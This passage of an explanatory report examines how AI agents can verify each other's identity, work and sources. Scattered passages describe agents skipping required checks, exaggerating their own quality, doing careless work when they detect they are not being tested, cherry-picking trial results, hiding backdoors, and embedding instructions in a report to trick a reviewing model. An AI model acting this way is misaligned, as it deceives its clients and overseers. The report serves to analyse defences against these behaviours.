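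Some agents forgot data they had already received, or identified each other and then waited forever. Others disagreed about which step they had reached. The models also left out or misspelled required fields when passing credentials along, which made the signature checks fail. These errors led agents to reject honest partners, but not to accept dishonest ones.

In a more serious error, an agent requesting a credential and the agent issuing it agreed that only one of them needed to prove its identity, and the issuer went ahead, even though their instructions required proof from both. This happened only once in more than 800 runs, but nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat. A deceptive agent would try to talk the other side into skipping a check, so the failure rate could be much higher in a real market.

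Letting the models run the procedure was also slow. Looking up identifiers and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code handle the credentials and leave the model to decide when to start a conversation, what to disclose and how to interpret the claims. Newer models would probably complete more runs, but ordinary code can stop whenever a check is missing, whatever the other agent says.

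The experiment did not address how agents in one organisation should learn which issuers to trust in another. The researchers suggest adapting the European Union's system of official lists of trusted issuers.

### Standards and payment schemes in late 2026

W3C has finished its general standards for credentials and status lists, but standards specifically for AI agents are still at an early stage. W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, formed in April 2026, says there is no agreed way to check who an agent is, who controls it or what it is allowed to do before dealing with it. The group is drafting one. W3C's *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group* plans a trust score backed by verifiable credentials. Members of the public propose and run Community Groups, and W3C says the groups' work does not necessarily represent its views.

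*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a directory modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. A central body would approve registries, which would in turn register agents. Buyers could choose among three levels of checking. The basic level checks the agent's certificates, the next also consults a public log of registrations, and the highest also confirms that the agent's key matches its internet domain records. All three check the agent's identity, not its skill. In a speed test, a prototype registered an agent in 58 milliseconds on average.

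Payment companies are further along. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Shopify's checkout service already uses Mastercard's Agent Pay, which verifies that a buyer has authorised an agent. A companion product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. Mastercard's chief executive said that the volume of purchases by agents was not yet significant. Visa announced in November that more than 140 participants had joined a programme where merchants and payment firms can run tests to prepare for purchases by agents. A few days later, Visa released a new version of its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

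Common rules across networks are still only planned. Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore company Ant International are working on a shared "know-your-agent" framework, according to dpa-AFX's *Ant International, Mastercard, Visa Collaborate On Know-Your-Agent Framework* (2026). It would link each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, assess the agent against security and behavioural requirements, and monitor it afterwards. Each network would still make its own decisions. Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that about two dozen firms formed another alliance in August to standardise how agents get authorisation to pay.

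Most of these payment schemes protect sellers and banks from a buyer's agent that has no right to spend the money. If the company hired its auditor through one of them, the auditor could learn that the company's agent had permission to pay $200, but the company would learn little about the auditor. Shops that accept cards have at least passed a bank's checks, but buyers may know a seller on x402 only by the address that receives its payments. The know-your-agent framework could help if the networks apply it to selling agents as well as buying agents.

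### One credential per person

Some credentials prove only that their holder is a real person. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue that websites will need them because AI is getting better and cheaper at passing for a person online. Their proposal assumes that AI cannot pass for a person offline or break the cryptography. An issuer might check a tax number, an identity document or a scan of a person's body. It must give each person at most one credential, and the credential must not let anyone trace what that person does online.

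Cryptography can meet both requirements. When someone joins a website, their software combines a secret in the credential with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. A person who tries to join the same site twice gets the same pseudonym, so the site can detect the second attempt. Different sites see different pseudonyms and cannot link them, even if they cooperate with the issuer. This achieves much the same as the single-use names that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001.

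An AI agent could use its operator's credential to show that a real person is behind it. If an agent working as an auditor cheats, the marketplace can suspend the operator's pseudonym, and the operator can't rejoin with a new key. The marketplace can also see that eight of its dozen auditors belong to one person, without knowing who that is. The victims would not know who the operator is either, so they could not sue. A person can also join a website with a credential and then let an AI agent use the account, so the credential does not show that a person wrote any particular message.

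Adler and colleagues expect that the credentials could be useful even if voluntary, because people would become suspicious of agents without one, much as Grossman's buyers assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. But this works only if honest people can easily get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity usable for online transactions. If issuers relied on such identification, many honest people couldn't get a credential and would look suspicious.

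They raise several other objections themselves:

- People may speak less freely because they fear that someone could trace their words, even if nobody can.
- Readers may dismiss what people without a credential say, and a hostile government could exploit this by keeping credentials from dissidents.
- A website could trick users into uploading identity documents by claiming that it needs to renew their credentials.
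- Issuers and large websites could gain a great deal of power, since they would decide which credentials count and who loses access.

The largest scheme of this kind is World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots* explains that World splits the code among several computers, which check whether it matches an earlier one without any of them holding the whole code. World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. A company executive quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* said that 18 million people had scanned their irises by April 2026. The same article reports that World has faced bans or regulatory action in Spain, Germany, Brazil,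 Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea.

In October 2026, World launched a service that lets people on Zoom calls prove that they are human. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* reports that World is also introducing World ID for Agents, which banks can use to identify AI agents through proofs from the people who sent them. Several financial firms have signed up as early partners for these services. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next*, found that some of these firms, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital currency, so their participation is weak evidence of demand.

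Access to credentials may become more uneven. The company behind World plans to shrink its presence in most countries and concentrate on five wealthy ones, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. People elsewhere could find it harder to get a credential that foreign websites had begun to expect.

### Renting a real person's credential

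A personhood check can work perfectly without stopping one party from posing as many. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, gave each person one account and regularly made them prove that they were human and had no other account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that many of these people were working for "puppeteers", who controlled their accounts and at best paid them to take the tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues calculated that by May 2022, 23 parties controlled at least 40% of accounts and received almost half of the network's rewards. The tests had still given the right results, because the accounts belonged to different people.

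The privacy rules make it easier to rent out a credential. Websites cannot link a person's pseudonyms, so a suspension on one site does not affect the person's accounts elsewhere. Someone who never meant to use a marketplace for code audits therefore loses nothing by renting out their place on it. Linking the pseudonyms would make renting riskier but remove the credentials' privacy protection.

Renting credentials still costs an attacker more than inventing accounts. Matt Moynahan, a critic of World quoted by Biometric Update, gives the example of a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. If people rented out their credentials for the same amount, an attacker would pay $440 instead of about 60 cents for the 11 reviewers that would satisfy the rule proposed for ERC-8004 scores.

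## How can an agent's claims about its own work be checked?

A credential can show who operates an auditor and which test it passed, but not whether it did its latest audit well. A buyer that cannot check the work may have to choose an auditor by how it describes itself, which can be worse than choosing at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated a system that assigned tasks to ten agents, whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven agents described their quality almost exactly, but the other three exaggerated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest.

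Choosing an agent at random for each of 100 tasks produced work with an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the agent that made the highest claim produced only 0.55, because every task went to an exaggerator. Choosing the agent that was actually best produced 0.95.

The paradox appears only when there are enough bad agents and they exaggerate enough. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share of dishonest ones and the size of their exaggerations, and relying on claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations. A test with real models covered only ten tasks. The agents were Claude Sonnet, the weaker Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku that could write only a sentence or two but claimed to be the best. Sonnet also graded the work, on a scale from 1 to 10. Relying on claims scored 8.90, while choosing at random and always choosing Sonnet both scored 9.30, so better information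 brought no benefit over random choice.

Prakash proposes labelling each quality score with its source: the agent itself, the platform's records, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark. Buyers can then ignore the scores that agents gave themselves. Prakash did not build a way to produce the other scores. The simulation used the true values as its "attested" scores, so 0.95 is the result with perfect checking, not the result of a real system. Unreliable labels can also do harm. In an earlier test with 15 tasks, reported in *LDP* (Prakash, 2026), a model combining several agents' answers did worse with inaccurate confidence scores than with none.

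Six kinds of check could give the company better information about its audit.

| Check | What it can establish | What the company must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A client paid this auditor for an audit | The client was independent and the work was good |
| Signed log | Nobody has changed the log since the auditor signed it | The entries were true and complete |
| Test of the output | A reported flaw is real | The auditor reported every flaw it found |
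| Repeated work | Another party got the same result | That party is honest and does not make the same mistakes |
| Hardware attestation | Certain software started on a genuine chip | The chip is secure and the software is good |
| Proof of computation | A certain model gave this reply to this prompt | The prompt was accurate and the model is competent |

### Receipts and logs

The simplest receipt for an agent's work is a payment on a public ledger. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fuller one, in which the client checks the work and then signs a statement that the agent completed a particular task to a given specification. The agent adds this statement to its public record, which can cost less than a cent.

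*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a service that requires both parties to a transaction to sign the record of it. Kroehl, whose company runs MolTrust, argues that a forger would therefore have to steal someone's key. This is true only if the forger wants to name a real client, because an operator can create two keys and sign as both client and agent. MolTrust tries to prevent this by penalising agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields of business, but nobody has yet tested this rule against serious attackers.

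A log records how the auditor worked, such as which files it opened and which tests it ran. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, and the auditor regularly sends the latest hash to the buyer or to a public ledger. If the auditor later changed an old entry, the log's hashes would no longer match those it had sent. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that signatures alone would not stop whoever keeps the log from deleting entries, so it proposes recording the hashes on a blockchain.

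None of this helps if an entry was false when the auditor wrote it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a blockchain can reveal tampering but cannot determine whether a model reasoned correctly or retrieved true information. A log is more useful when someone other than the auditor writes it. The company could have the auditor work on a company computer and record every test there. The company would then know that the auditor ran 4,000 tests, but not whether they were the right ones.

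### Why a flaw is easier to confirm than its absence

An auditor that reports a flaw can supply an input that makes the program fail. The company's agent runs the program on that input, on an isolated computer in case the input is an attack. This often takes only seconds, and the company doesn't have to trust the auditor.

A report that a program has no flaws is a claim about every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task, before assigning it, into parts that the client can check. For example, the company could ask for a mathematical proof that the program never refunds more than a customer paid. Software can check such a proof, which would cover every input but would not rule out flaws that nobody had thought to ask about.

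Planting flaws is a rougher but broader check. Suppose the company secretly adds ten flaws to a copy of its program, and the auditor finds eight of them and four real ones. If the auditor finds real flaws at the same rate, the program had about five real flaws (4 ÷ 0.8), so about one remains. With only ten planted flaws, though, the auditor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 80%, the company could plant 14 flaws and require the auditor to find them all. An auditor with a rate of 80% would pass only 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

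Knowing the detection rate tells the company how much a clean report is worth. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the program contains a serious flaw. If the auditor detects 80% of such flaws and reports none beyond the planted ones, the chance falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6)

or 12%. If the auditor had done no work, a clean report would leave the chance at 40%.

Planted flaws also make it harder for an auditor to keep a valuable flaw for itself, because the auditor cannot be sure the flaw is real. The method works only if the planted flaws look like real ones and are about as hard to find. An auditor that has an older version of the program could compare the two versions to see which lines the company had changed.

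Tests of the output can miss harm that the auditor has hidden. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can complete a job and still leave a backdoor in the work, so an auditor that also repairs flaws could add a backdoor while fixing them. If the company uses a language model to review the audit report, the report could contain instructions that trick the model into approving it.

### Repeating the work

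The company could hire a second auditor. If this auditor also detects 80% of serious flaws, and misses flaws independently of the first, two clean reports reduce the chance of a flaw from 40% to 2.6%. If both auditors use the same model and miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 12%, as it was after one clean report. A second audit doubles the bill, so the company may want one for only a random sample of audits.

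Someone else can check the narrower claim that a seller used the model it advertised by running that model on the same input and seeing whether the replies match exactly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains why this is difficult with language models. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them affects the result. That order can depend on the software and on how many requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in the result can change one word of the reply, and then everything after it.

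Some methods therefore compare fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations and allow for small differences. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes these methods as effective when the checker has the full prompt, the random seed and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Customers of a company that keeps its model private don't have the weights.

### Secure hardware

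Some chips can run software in a protected area, where they encrypt the memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter it. An auditor could use such a chip to show a client which software it runs:

1. The operator loads the auditor's software into the protected area.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
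3. The company's agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. If they match, it sends its confidential code over an encrypted connection.

This protection now causes little slowdown on well-configured systems. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed language models by about 1% to 3% on such systems, and by 30% to 40% with standard software. At 3%, the auditor's $160 computing bill would rise by about $5. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this field, did not measure the overhead of the attestation step or test whether the protection was secure.

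Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that an attacker could forge valid attestations on the first generation of AMD server processors to include a protection called SEV-SNP. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have also shown that physical attacks can extract the signing keys, which makes attestations worthless. Manufacturers do not promise to prevent physical attacks, but the company hiring an auditor has to worry about them because the auditor's operator may own the computer.

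### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the hardware. A model's provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the user's prompt. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs have recently become much faster for large models. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second on one H100 chip. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with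 the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Solberg's system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token request to a smaller model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Its proofs cover the whole reply, including the point where it stops, whereas FlashProve's cover a single token by default. But about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would together reveal a model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

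Both systems are still far too expensive for the audit. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and FlashProve's use about 72 to 94 times as much computing. If the auditor spent its $160 entirely on running a model, proofs at these rates would add roughly $6,600 to $15,000 to the cost of a $200 job. The company's program might also be too long, because FlashProve accepts only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the longest text Solberg tested had 16,384. Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and Sable's version produced the same next token as the original at only 86% of positions in one test.

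Song proposes proving random samples of the original model's calculation instead. If a fraction *σ* of the calculation is wrong, *k* samples all miss the errors with probability (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. When half is wrong, 20 samples all miss the errors about once in a million attempts. But a dishonest provider can retry in private until the samples miss, so Song uses 315 samples. A provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the calculation can still pass at the default settings. Lowering this limit from half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples.

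Anthropic's researchers suggest that a developer could use FlashProve to show that an advanced security model had checked its software, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. Such a proof would show that the model replied "no flaws found", but not that the reply was correct. There are currently no plans to put FlashProve into use. Anthropic does not promise that the system's code matches the formally verified protocol, so a mistake in the code could undermine the proofs.

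### When genuine evidence misleads

An auditor may work hard when it recognises a test but do careless work for paying clients. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can learn to pass known tests without being competent, and recommend generating new ones. New tests may not be enough, because frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, according to research cited by Tomašev and colleagues. Planting flaws in real jobs makes it harder for an auditor to treat tests and jobs differently, because neglecting a job also risks failing a test.

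Sellers can also choose which results to show. An auditor that finds half of all planted flaws has about a 1% chance of finding at least nine out of ten in a single trial. If it runs 100 trials in private, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one such result, which it can then advertise with a genuine log. Buyers can avoid this by running the trial themselves. They could also count only trials that the auditor announced in advance on a public ledger, and treat any missing results as failures.

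A dishonest auditor could use the same trick within one audit by asking a model about the same code repeatedly until a reply missed the flaw, then presenting that reply with a valid proof. Sable ties the model's random choices to a number from the client, which stops the model's provider from trying different seeds. But the auditor is the provider's client, so it could pick a new number each time. To prevent this, the company would have to choose the number and the exact prompt itself.

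A proof can also be valid when the right program ran on false inputs. An operator could remove a faulty file before giving the code to its auditor, though comparing hashes would reveal this. The operator could also intercept the auditor's query to a database of known flaws and send back an empty answer, which would be harder to notice. Song says explicitly that FlashProve-Next cannot prove that outside tools' answers are true, so the company would have to check those separately.

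### Recording how strong each check was

Later clients may want to know how an auditor's past work was checked, as well as whether it passed. Chishti and colleagues propose a system, AgentReputation, that would record the method, result, date and strength of each check, along with any later dispute. It would rank running tests above an automated scan of the code, and an expert's attempt to break the program above both. Each agent would have separate records for different kinds of work.

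Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client that needs an audit of a program controlling $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security audits. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and experts judged 85% of those audits successful. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher, but AgentReputation would rank the second higher.

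This is a design, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better choices. Chishti and colleagues want stronger checks to count for more in an agent's record, but ranking checks by strength doesn't establish how many automated scans should count as much as one expert review. They acknowledge that measuring a check's strength is an unsolved problem. Agents and checkers could also collude, so they suggest assigning checkers at random. In their example, the chosen auditor succeeds by finding four flaws that others confirm, but they don't explain how to score an auditor that correctly finds none.

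Kroehl instead asks how outsiders can tell whether a marketplace follows its own published rules for admitting agents, and proposes a calculation that anyone can repeat from public data. The planned full version would require at least 101 participants, spread over at least four independent groups, to rely on the marketplace's rules. No participant could hold more than 10% of the voting weight, and no group more than 33%. The full version would also include a 31-day period for objections.

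MolTrust's basic services have run since March 2026, but its registry held only dozens of agents in June. The calculation can run on a test network with at least 11 participants, but the full version still lacks some necessary software. Even if it worked as planned, the calculation would measure how widely and independently participants had adopted the rules, but would not test whether the marketplace was right to admit a particular auditor or whether that auditor's work was good.

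## How can claims about the world be checked when sources may be planted?

An audit report also contains claims about things outside the audit. In the earlier example, the auditor said that a code library in the company's program had no known flaws, although the library's maintainers had announced a serious one the week before. A log of the auditor's work would not reveal the mistake. The company's agent has to check other sources, and some of the pages it finds may be wrong or planted to mislead it.

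### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose the report says that the payment library has no known flaws and that an independent laboratory approved it in May. The company's agent could check this in five steps:

1. **Splitting.** It divides the sentence into claims that can be true or false separately: the library has no known flaws, a laboratory approved it in May, and the laboratory is independent of the library's makers.
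2. **Searching.** For each claim, it looks for sources that might contradict it as well as sources that might support it.
3. **Testing support.** It opens each source and checks that the relevant passage is about the same library, version and date.
4. **Tracing.** It finds out where each source got its information, and counts sources with the same origin only once.
5. **Deciding.** It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not established.

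The maintainers' announcement contradicts the first claim. If the agent finds nothing reliable about the laboratory, it should abstain from judging the other two claims rather than call them false. The company can then ask the auditor for the laboratory's report.

Most of these steps have been used before. FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, sorted claims into supported, refuted and "not enough info". SAFE, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, split long answers into separate facts and searched for each one. But FEVER took its evidence from Wikipedia and SAFE from Google's search results, so neither was designed for cases where an opponent writes the evidence.

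### Five pages with one origin

Suppose the agent gives the laboratory's approval a 50% chance of being real. It then finds five pages that mention the approval: two news articles, a blog, a forum post and a product comparison. If the pages are independent, and each is four times as likely to appear when the approval is real as when it is not, together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The chance rises to 99.9%, far above the 90% the company requires.

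The agent then notices that all five pages misspell the laboratory's name in the same way. It follows their links back to a press release on a website registered in April. If none of the five writers checked the story, their pages add no evidence beyond the press release. A press release from an ordinary publisher would count once and raise the chance that the approval is real to 80%. But if a deceiver planted it, and would have done so whether or not the approval was real, the chance stays at 50%.

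The agent cannot count on finding a shared spelling mistake, because a language model could rewrite the press release in five different styles and make the pages look independent. The agent therefore needs evidence that a copyist could not supply, such as a signed certificate from the laboratory, which it can check with a key obtained from somewhere other than the five pages.

### Three citation errors

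| Error | Example | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The report cites a certificate that nobody issued | Look up the certificate |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | The certificate covers an older version of the library | Compare the certificate with the claim |
| The source supports the claim but is false | The press release announces an approval that never happened | Trace it to its origin and look for independent evidence |

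In *GitSearch* (2026), a paper on software that writes fact-checks, reviewers judge separately whether the sources exist, whether they support the text and whether the text is correct. A single score for citation quality would not show which of these tests a fact-check failed.

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs that propose notes to Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X correct misleading posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that at least 95% of a new program's latest 50 notes must have working links, which catches most invented sources. When a post contains pictures or video, the largest of these programs also compares that media with screenshots of the cited pages to test whether the source supports the note. A convincing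 page with false contents could pass both checks.

### How accurate are automated fact-checkers?

X's users often ask its AI assistant, Grok, whether a post is true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true.

Wack and Warren asked Perplexity, another AI search service, to judge a sample of the posts Grok had judged. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two models that search the web can both rely on the same false page.

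Wack and Warren also cite a comparison of Grok-3, an older model, with three professional fact-checkers who rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers agreed so little, the comparison is weak evidence of how often any of them was right.

Many of Grok's answers were also hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. An agent that receives an answer without a named source or link cannot test the source or trace the claim's origin, so it has to trust Grok.

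### Fraudulent shops in chatbots' answers

In June 2026, the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending copies of real shops' websites to shoppers. National Trading Standards' official announcement, *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, lists four sites that imitated the shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley and one that imitated the home furnishings chain Dunelm. The sites took payment for goods that never arrived, and AI recommendations brought them hundreds of visitors a day.

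TechSpot and several other outlets covered the story, but their accounts also go back to Ask Silver, so they count as one source for what ChatGPT recommended, as the five pages about the laboratory do.

National Trading Standards blames chatbots' recommendations of fake shops on criminals who "poison" the data from which language models learn. It cites research showing that a small number of malicious documents can be enough to do this, but no evidence that it happened in this case. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, which suggests that ChatGPT found them by searching the web while answering. If so, screening search results would do more to prevent such cases than cleaning up training data.

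Vorniceanu (2026), presenting the views of the payments consultant Chris Jones, reports that Russell & Bromley went into administration in January and became part of the retailer Next. This also helped the scammers, because the brand no longer had its own website against which a shopper or an AI agent could check the copies.

A larger test suggests that the problem extends beyond a few shops. In September 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands and analysed 6,795 answers. Infobae reports that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that more than half of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, and only 9% gave a warning.

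unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that 351 of the 718 addresses classed as risky were suspected fakes, while the other 367 no longer worked. Dead addresses can still become dangerous, because a fraudster can register one and inherit every link that points to it. Podqi wrote the test questions itself, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. It also sells protection against fake shops, and one of the brands it tested is a client.

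Attackers also target login pages. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft asked four chatbots about the login pages of large banks and retailers, and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. At that rate, if the errors were independent, an agent that asked 100 such questions would have an 82% chance of receiving at least one malicious link.

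### Do language models weigh credibility?

A planted page can match a question perfectly and read like a professional publication. To reject it, a model has to check who published it and whether an independent source confirms it.

ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test in which the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results and asked nine models for recommendations. Six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or added caveats. Only the newest model, Claude Fable 5, consistently left the company out and said it could not verify the company.

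Most of the models evidently did not require independent confirmation. The test doesn't show whether relevance or style persuaded them, or whether they would have trusted a less reputable publisher just as much. To find out, researchers could show models the same text attributed first to a respected publisher and then to an unknown one, then vary the style while keeping the publisher the same.

Models also differ in how well they detect warning signs. Manic (2026) reports in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping trips, though Claude Opus never did.

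Planted pages probably work best when few honest pages cover the same subject. Landymore describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. In Podqi's test, questions about large brands produced risky sites about half as often as questions about small ones.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports how chatbots answered questions about a brand that the marketing company had made up. Microsoft's Copilot handled neutral questions but did badly on leading ones that presupposed false details. ChatGPT answered at least 53 of 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi, so a model can also get facts wrong when nobody is deceiving it.

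One defence is to leave less of the judgement to the model, for example by having a shopping agent buy only from shops that someone has already checked. Vorniceanu describes a directory of Visa-verified merchants and notes that platforms such as Shopify check sellers when they join. Without such a list, the agent can start from a brand's main website and follow its links to regional shops, as Podqi advises. Both methods favour established sellers. A genuine company founded last month may have no more independent coverage than Fractl's invented one, so an agent that rejects everything it cannot verify will also reject honest newcomers.

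### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes relies on people to judge corrections, but does not simply count their votes. Users propose short notes on misleading posts, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system publishes a note only if it appeals to people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula with which it models each rating:

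rating ≈ *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how much more generous this rater is than others. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale that in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generous raters and political sympathy. The computer chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note normally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40 to appear.

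Suppose *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.40 for every rater, and raters sit at either −0.5 or +0.5 on the political scale. One note gets 90 ratings of "helpful" from the left and 10 of "not helpful" from the right. The formula fits these ratings exactly if *f*ₙ is −1 and *i*ₙ is 0.10, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. Another note wins over 85% of raters on each side. Its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.45, so it appears. (The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

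This makes it hard for one political camp to publish a note just by outnumbering the other. But the formula doesn't measure truth, so it can let through a mistake that both sides believe or block an accurate correction that one side dislikes.

### Accuracy, coverage and speed

Published notes appear mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an automated checker judged 11.7% of health notes rated "helpful" to be irrelevant to the post and 14.0% to be incorrect. Some had little to do with the evidence they cited. The checker also makes mistakes, so these error rates are approximate.

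*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published only 8.3% of the Community Notes that users submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that users had questioned displayed a note. Grok judged more than 9,000 of these posts false, so at most about a tenth of those false posts could have displayed one.

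The absence of a Community Note on an X post is poor evidence that the post is true. Users wrote 2,981 notes saying that questioned posts were not misleading, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear. Readers therefore cannot tell a post that volunteers have checked and found accurate from one that nobody has checked.

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 people to assess claims from about 2,250 posts about vaccines. False claims that seemed harder to check were less likely to get a public note, so coverage was worst where readers most needed help. The researchers think volunteers avoid the effort of judging notes on plausible falsehoods, but the study observed existing posts and could not vary their difficulty.

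Delay reduces the benefit further. Wack and colleagues cite an estimate that a note reduces later reposts by 46%. If half of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, the note prevents only 23% of the total. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut later reposts by about 50%, while those that took more than 47 hours had little effect. An AI agent that reads a post and acts on it within seconds will usually do so before a note appears.

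### Notes written by AI

AI programs have increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number published each day rose by 86% in the year after X let AI programs write them. In June 2026, the largest program, which X's own team runs, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for publication. No human writer had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had a published one. On posts where this program and another writer both proposed a note and did not later delete it, the program was first 60% of the time.

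In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own program for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it wrote with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI notes were published (13% against 18%), but X's rules had often forced the program to start later, so its notes had less time to collect ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. Politically moderate raters liked the AI notes most.

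These results measure approval rather than accuracy. Raters thought the AI notes were more neutral and better sourced, but a language model can easily write in a neutral tone even when the note is wrong. X's program also uses a version of Grok trained on notes that people previously found helpful, so it could learn to please raters as well as to inform them. This version is from the same model family as the assistant that answers users' questions, so if Grok calls a post false and a note written by Grok agrees, readers should not count them as independent opinions.

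### Coordinated raters

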